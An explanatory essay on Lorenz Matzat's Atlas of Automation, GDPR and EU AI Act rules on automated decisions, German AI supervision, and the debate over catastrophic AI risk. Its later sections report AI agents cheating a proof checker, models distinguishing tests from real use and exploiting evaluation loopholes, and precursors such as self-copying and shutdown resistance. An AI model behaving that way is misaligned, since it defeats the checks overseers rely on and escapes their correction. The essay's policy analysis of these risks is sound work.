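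The team gave each entry points for its relevance to participation. It asked whether a system only makes recommendations or carries out decisions itself, and whether it can harm the environment, the common good, self-determination, physical integrity or participation. It also considered what operators and affected people can do, for instance whether they can appeal, and whether the state or a company runs the system.

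One entry in the Atlas resembles the invented school example from the founders' manifesto. Since 2017 the Berlin district of Tempelhof-Schöneberg had used the Intelligent Zoning Engine to draw its school catchment areas. The program uses pupils' addresses, school places and population data for individual blocks, and officials set the criteria, such as short walks to school. According to the manufacturer, officials can also add social composition as a criterion. The Atlas points out that the software could therefore reduce or increase segregation.

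A points system helps researchers decide what to examine first, but it does not measure harm. The Atlas's method chapter lists the questions but not the points each answer earned or how the team added them up. Readers cannot recalculate the zoning program's score, so the rating does not meet the Atlas's own demand for intelligibility.

### The GDPR and the word "solely"

When the Atlas appeared, the GDPR had applied for less than a year. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. Matzat's reading list includes a legal study by Stephan Dreyer and Wolfgang Schulz (2018, available from reframetech), who call the rule a ban in principle "with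 far-reaching exceptions".

Matzat reports that unnamed critics considered the GDPR's exceptions too broad and its right to be told about automated decisions too weakly worded. The Atlas leaves open whether the regulation goes far enough, but it names two possible gaps. The first was that SCHUFA did not have to explain its scores because the banks made the decisions. The European Court of Justice largely closed this gap in 2023. The second is in predictive policing, where software that marks a whole neighbourhood as a likely crime scene makes no decision about an individual, so the GDPR does not apply.

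The word "solely" is a bigger obstacle to applying Article 22 to Matzat's own examples than the exceptions are. Germany's asylum office uses software that analyses recordings of applicants' speech to check whether they come from the region they claim. The Atlas puts the software's error rate at about 20 per cent initially and, according to the office, 15 per cent later. The office had used it about 6,000 times by mid-November 2018. An official makes the final decision, so on a literal reading Article 22 does not apply. The court's reasoning on credit scores might extend to this software, but an applicant would first have to show that officials rely heavily on its result.

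Matzat infers that a false assessment enters about 20 of every 100 asylum decisions. This is correct if the software gets 20 per cent of all recordings wrong. However, he also labels the figure "false positive", and a false positive rate normally covers only the people whom a system should have cleared. If 80 of 100 applicants told the truth about their origin, a false positive rate of 20 per cent would mean that 16 of them came under suspicion, and the rate would not cover errors about the other 20 applicants.

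German administrative law was stricter than the GDPR in one respect. The Atlas explains that an authority may fully automate a procedure only where a law permits it, and that the software must recognise cases its programmers did not foresee, so that a person can examine them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

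### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the Atlas's recommendations. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education, credit decisions, policing, border control and the courts. Providers, the Act's term for those who develop such systems, must manage risks, check their training data and keep technical documentation. These duties cover much of what Matzat meant by intelligibility, although the documentation is for supervisory authorities and the systems' users, not the public.

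Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system in a decision about someone must tell that person, which amounts to the labelling duty that Matzat supported. Article 86 also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that a human makes based on the software's output.

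The Act also covers tools like COMPAS. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Tools that also use other facts, such as past offences, can be legal but count as high-risk when the police use them. These rules concern predictions about people, so they do not seem to cover software that marks neighbourhoods, which the GDPR does not cover either.

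Most of the high-risk duties did not yet apply in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed above, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved to 2 August 2028.

The articles on registration and explanation lie outside the postponed sections, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are among those postponed. Anyone who demanded an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027 would probably have a weak case. Some labelling rules started on time. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists the duties to tell people that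 they are talking to a chatbot and to mark deepfakes, but neither duty requires anyone to tell a jobseeker that software has rejected an application.

If a provider has put a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, eleven years after the Atlas. The regulation sets this deadline in its rule on systems already in use or on sale, though Cooley presents it as the deadline for all high-risk systems meant for authorities.

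### Registers, impact assessments and private companies

The Atlas called on municipalities, the German states and the federal government to create a register of software that affects participation. It cited New York, where a task force had begun in 2018 to document the city's automated decisions. Under the AI Act, providers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. Much of the database will be public, but entries on policing, migration and border control will not. Germany will also keep a non-public register of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power supply. The EU database is narrower than the register the Atlas proposed, because it covers only AI, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A simple program that calculates benefits can therefore affect participation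 without appearing in the database.

Providers can also declare that their system falls under one of the listed uses but poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to exempt such systems from registration. Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states refused but simplified the registration entry. It no longer has to include a short summary of why the provider sees no significant risk, which an outsider would need to challenge the claim. The provider must still document its assessment, and authorities can ask for it.

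The Atlas based its approach to impact assessment on the medical principle of doing no harm. Its introduction describes Wanzer, a small town near the former inner-German border, where lorries filled the main road after navigation software had shown drivers how to avoid a motorway toll. The Atlas's form of assessment would cover effects on such residents, who never used the software. Article 27 of the AI Act is narrower. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Navigation software of this kind is not on the high-risk list.

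The Atlas also proposed quality controls for private companies whose products can have collective effects. Krafft and Zweig similarly argue that decision software belongs to "public IT" when it affects people's chances to participate in society. The AI Act binds private providers, whoever their customers are, but for most of the listed uses they check their own compliance. According to the Omnibus, outside testing bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, while AI in regulated products has its own procedures.

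### Supervision in Germany

Some politicians had wanted much more outside testing. In 2017 the Social Democrats campaigned for an "Algorithm TÜV", named after the German organisations that inspect cars and machinery. The Atlas expressed reservations about the idea because a single institution could hardly meet the needs of every sector. It favoured extending the powers of existing authorities, but said that many of them lacked the staff, equipment and will to examine complex systems.

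Germany's law on enforcing the AI Act, which took effect on 29 July 2026, divides supervision in a similar way. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, describes this as a hybrid approach. It supervises areas that had no regulator for such products, coordinates the other authorities and receives complaints. The financial regulator BaFin and the media authorities continue to supervise their own fields. None of the accounts of the law mentions Matzat or the Atlas, so the similarity is not evidence that either influenced it. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, welcomed the Bundesnetzagentur's central role and called for capable supervision to be built up quickly.

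Dividing the work complicates the supervision of credit scoring. BaFin supervises a bank's use of a credit score, but the bureau that calculates the score is not on BaFin's list and would seem to fall to the Bundesnetzagentur. Data protection authorities keep their powers over both, and Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that they usually matter more to companies than the Bundesnetzagentur does. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) notes that there is no binding procedure for settling disagreements between these bodies.

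Supervision of the state is weaker still, although public authorities were a main concern of the Atlas. A company that fails to carry out a required impact assessment risks a fine of up to 50,000 euros, but a public body risks none. Simmons & Simmons doubt that EU law permits a complete exemption. The states supervise their own schools and police. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) also has a special rule for federal tax authorities, which the Bundesnetzagentur may act against only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case against its own administration.

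The law creates a separate chamber, which takes no instructions, for AI in policing, border control and the courts, except where state authorities are responsible. Its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. The chamber must report to parliament every year, and its first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027.

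## Why Matzat preferred "automated decision-making" to "AI", and the dispute over catastrophic risk

The AI Act and the German law that enforces it both apply to "artificial intelligence". Matzat thought this term poorly suited to the subject, and in his 2019 essay for Brüggemann and colleagues he writes, in the first person, that "automated decision-making" describes the new developments better. The Atlas of Automation contains similar advice under the heading "Speak of ADM instead of AI", but it is unsigned, so only the essay is certainly his view.

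### The argument for the term

Matzat begins with how the meaning of "AI" changed. In the 1980s people used it for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. By 2019 they mostly meant machine learning. He complains that people outside the field used the term very vaguely, and that some credited the technology with almost magical powers. After the German government published its AI strategy in late 2018, people called almost anything to do with digitisation "AI".

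Experts also disagreed about whether a machine can be intelligent in the way a person is. An investigator doesn't have to settle that question, because a jobseeker whose prospects a program rates as poor has the same problem whether or not the program is intelligent.

Matzat thinks the main issue for society is that people let machines prepare decisions and sometimes carry them out. The machine may be a complex neural network or a simple program that combines, weights and sorts data by fixed rules. He asks whether the software that calculated Hartz IV payments, Germany's basic unemployment benefit at the time, already counts as automated decision-making. If it does, a reporter has reason to examine it, although the AI Act does not cover programs that only follow rules people wrote.

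Public debate often turned to superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than humans. Matzat and colleagues thought such "nightmare visions" obscured the fact that people were already letting software make decisions that affect participation. They also wanted to make clear that the people who commission, develop and introduce a system remain responsible, even when the system carries out the decision.

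Their entry on the diesel emissions scandal shows why this matters. Matzat and colleagues write that the engine control, programmed on the orders of Volkswagen and other carmakers, implemented the "decision" (their quotation marks) to take part in the fraud. The exhaust fumes mainly affected the health of older people and children. Such a fraud could be carried out without AI, using a simple rule that cleans the exhaust fully only if the readings match the official test. People ordered and wrote that rule, so there was somebody to hold responsible.

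The engine software in this example made no decisions about any particular person, and the Atlas also covers traffic lights and navigation apps. If "ADM" includes all of these, the term is nearly as broad as "AI", which Matzat found too vague.

In another respect, the term is too narrow. Matzat lists prioritising, classifying, associating and filtering as the ways software reaches decisions, and a chatbot that writes an answer does something else. According to Loi, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), AlgorithmWatch has since studied how well the safeguards of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, worked against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland. A false answer may harm a voter who reads it, even though nobody has delegated a decision about that voter to software.

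### The catastrophic-risk view

People who hold the catastrophic-risk view believe that very capable AI could cause disaster for society or humanity as a whole, and that preventing this should be a priority. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite two common reference points. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction.

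One route to such a disaster is loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Researchers can already look for precursors, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other machines or its resistance to shutdown. The document adds that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own.

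Accountability would come too late in that case. The Finnish loan applicant could complain, a tribunal could rule in his favour, and the lender could change its practice. ProPublica could check the COMPAS scores because courts had already used them and the defendants' later behaviour was on record. Both cases depended on working institutions and on a mistake that somebody could still stop, and an irreversible disaster might leave neither.

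Testing before release, the obvious alternative, has become less reliable. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that governments initiated after a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed. Engineers programmed the diesel engines' software to beat tests in much the same way, but a language model can learn to tell a test from real use without such instruction.

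Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting makes sense when a harm can be undone, but conclusive evidence of an irreversible harm might come only from the disaster itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that the evidence so far justifies continued monitoring, but that it is uncertain how fast capabilities will grow relative to progress in safety research.

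Loi and colleagues write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on machines with general human-level abilities. They mainly criticise longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They argue that multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by almost endless future generations gives a result that outweighs any present concern, including human rights. They also object that the 1 per cent is a personal judgement, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials.

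The first objection does not refute the catastrophic-risk view, because the view does not depend on counting future generations. A 1 per cent chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The second objection is harder to answer. If the chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,000. No series of trials can establish which probability is right, but that uncertainty does not justify setting it at zero.

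Loi and colleagues also describe a slower route to collapse, in which human rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats. If they are right, work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe. They suspect that longtermists underrate such risks because complex chains of causes are harder to model, but concede that research would be needed to show how common this bias is.

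### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Matzat and colleagues offered no direct evidence in 2019 that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from other problems. Their closest evidence was a 2018 study by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which found that industry largely shaped British reporting on AI and that journalists rarely scrutinised its statements.

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, has since accused the industry of doing this on purpose. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which from 1953 responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future dangers, so that present ones look small and only the companies that make AI seem able to control it. In March 2023 some executives, including Elon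 Musk, called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

This sequence fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that politicians changed their minds about what AI could do after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Kayser-Bril attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but leading scientists signed it too, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

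Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the United States. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm, or the harm's likelihood and impact. The third experiment asked for all three ratings.

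The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no figure.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
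| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 effects were absent, a 5 per cent threshold would produce an average of 3.45 false positives (69 × 0.05), so they also calculated stricter values that account for the number of tests. Both increases in the first row pass the stricter test, but in the other rows only the 0.18 does.

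The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly misses statistical significance after correction (P = 0.051), and no such effect appeared in the larger third study. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

A few alarming headlines, then, do not seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the distraction claim as refuted. But the reported figures are ratings, and a participant can rate both dangers highly, whereas a parliament has limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Hoes made a similarly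 limited claim when she told the University of Zurich that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

There is little evidence on institutions. Loi and colleagues point to 336 million dollars that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but nobody knows whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. The International AI Safety Report is a clearer case. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other work, including that of a United Nations panel. This division of labour could be sensible if governments give the panel as much attention as the report.

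Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people's concern rises more when they hear about nearer harms, such as losing their jobs. If the industry did have the strategy that Kayser-Bril describes, it would have had to work mainly on politicians.

### Software that does what nobody asked for

The other disagreement is about whether "decisions delegated by humans" still describes the technology. In his 2019 essay, Matzat reported that some people thought machine learning had exhausted its potential and expected an "AI winter", a period of little interest or funding. He did not say that he agreed. No such winter followed. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and the best systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions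 from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Some of these systems now work as agents and may not do what people asked. Stockhausen (2026), in *100 KI-Agenten von Google*, reports that Google DeepMind assigned 100 agents to produce mathematical proofs. One found a gap in the checking system, and 27 minutes later the agents had completed every open task by cheating. Other agents exposed the cheating but could not stop it.

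The software in the diesel scandal cheated a test because people had ordered it to, whereas people at DeepMind had ordered proofs. Matzat's claim about responsibility still holds, since DeepMind chose the task, the agents and the faulty checking system. His method works less well here because it starts with who commissioned the software and for what purpose, and knowing that the purpose was to prove theorems gives no hint of what happened. Documentation of a system's purpose cannot include behaviour that nobody intended, so an investigator would have to watch the agents at work.

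Unintended results do not require advanced AI, though, as an example in the Atlas shows. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within milliseconds, without human involvement, to profit from tiny price movements. Matzat and colleagues link them to the Flash Crash, a brief stock market collapse in 2010, and warn that such systems can severely damage national economies. None of the firms that delegated their trades to these programs had intended a crash. The Atlas also covers autonomous weapons. Its idea of ADM therefore extends beyond loans and job applications, even though its recommendation dismisses the extreme scenarios.

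Both camps want somebody other than the maker to examine these systems. The Atlas suggests audit procedures that the state defines for private companies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* looks to the European Commission's AI Office and national safety institutes for oversight. Bengio and colleagues note that most companies' risk management is still voluntary. Auditors of a credit score need to know about the data, the errors and the people they affect, while auditors of a powerful agent need to know whether it can copy itself, resist shutdown or behave differently during a test. Public bodies have to divide limited staff and money between these tasks.

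### Matzat after AlgorithmWatch

Matzat left AlgorithmWatch's day-to-day work in March 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, but remained a shareholder. He had been a visiting professor at the University of Leipzig since late 2021, and by the time AlgorithmWatch announced Christina Elmer as a new shareholder, he was working on Polaris, a Swiss platform for reliable journalism. In 2023 he and the Swiss journalist Rosanna Grüter founded JETZT STUDIOS. They expected generative AI to change the media fundamentally and wanted to help journalism and non-profit organisations through the change. In March 2024 AlgorithmWatch announced that he had given up his share to concentrate on the new company (AlgorithmWatch, 2024).

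By 2024 Matzat was using the term he had once advised against. The handbook he and Elmer published that year has "KI", the German abbreviation for AI, in its title. "Automated decision-making" would have been an awkward name for tools that help journalists write and research.

Matzat does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risk, apart from the unsigned passage on superintelligence in the Atlas. Loi and colleagues wrote their position paper more than a year after he gave up his share, and Kayser-Bril's article followed in April 2026, so neither is evidence of what Matzat thinks.
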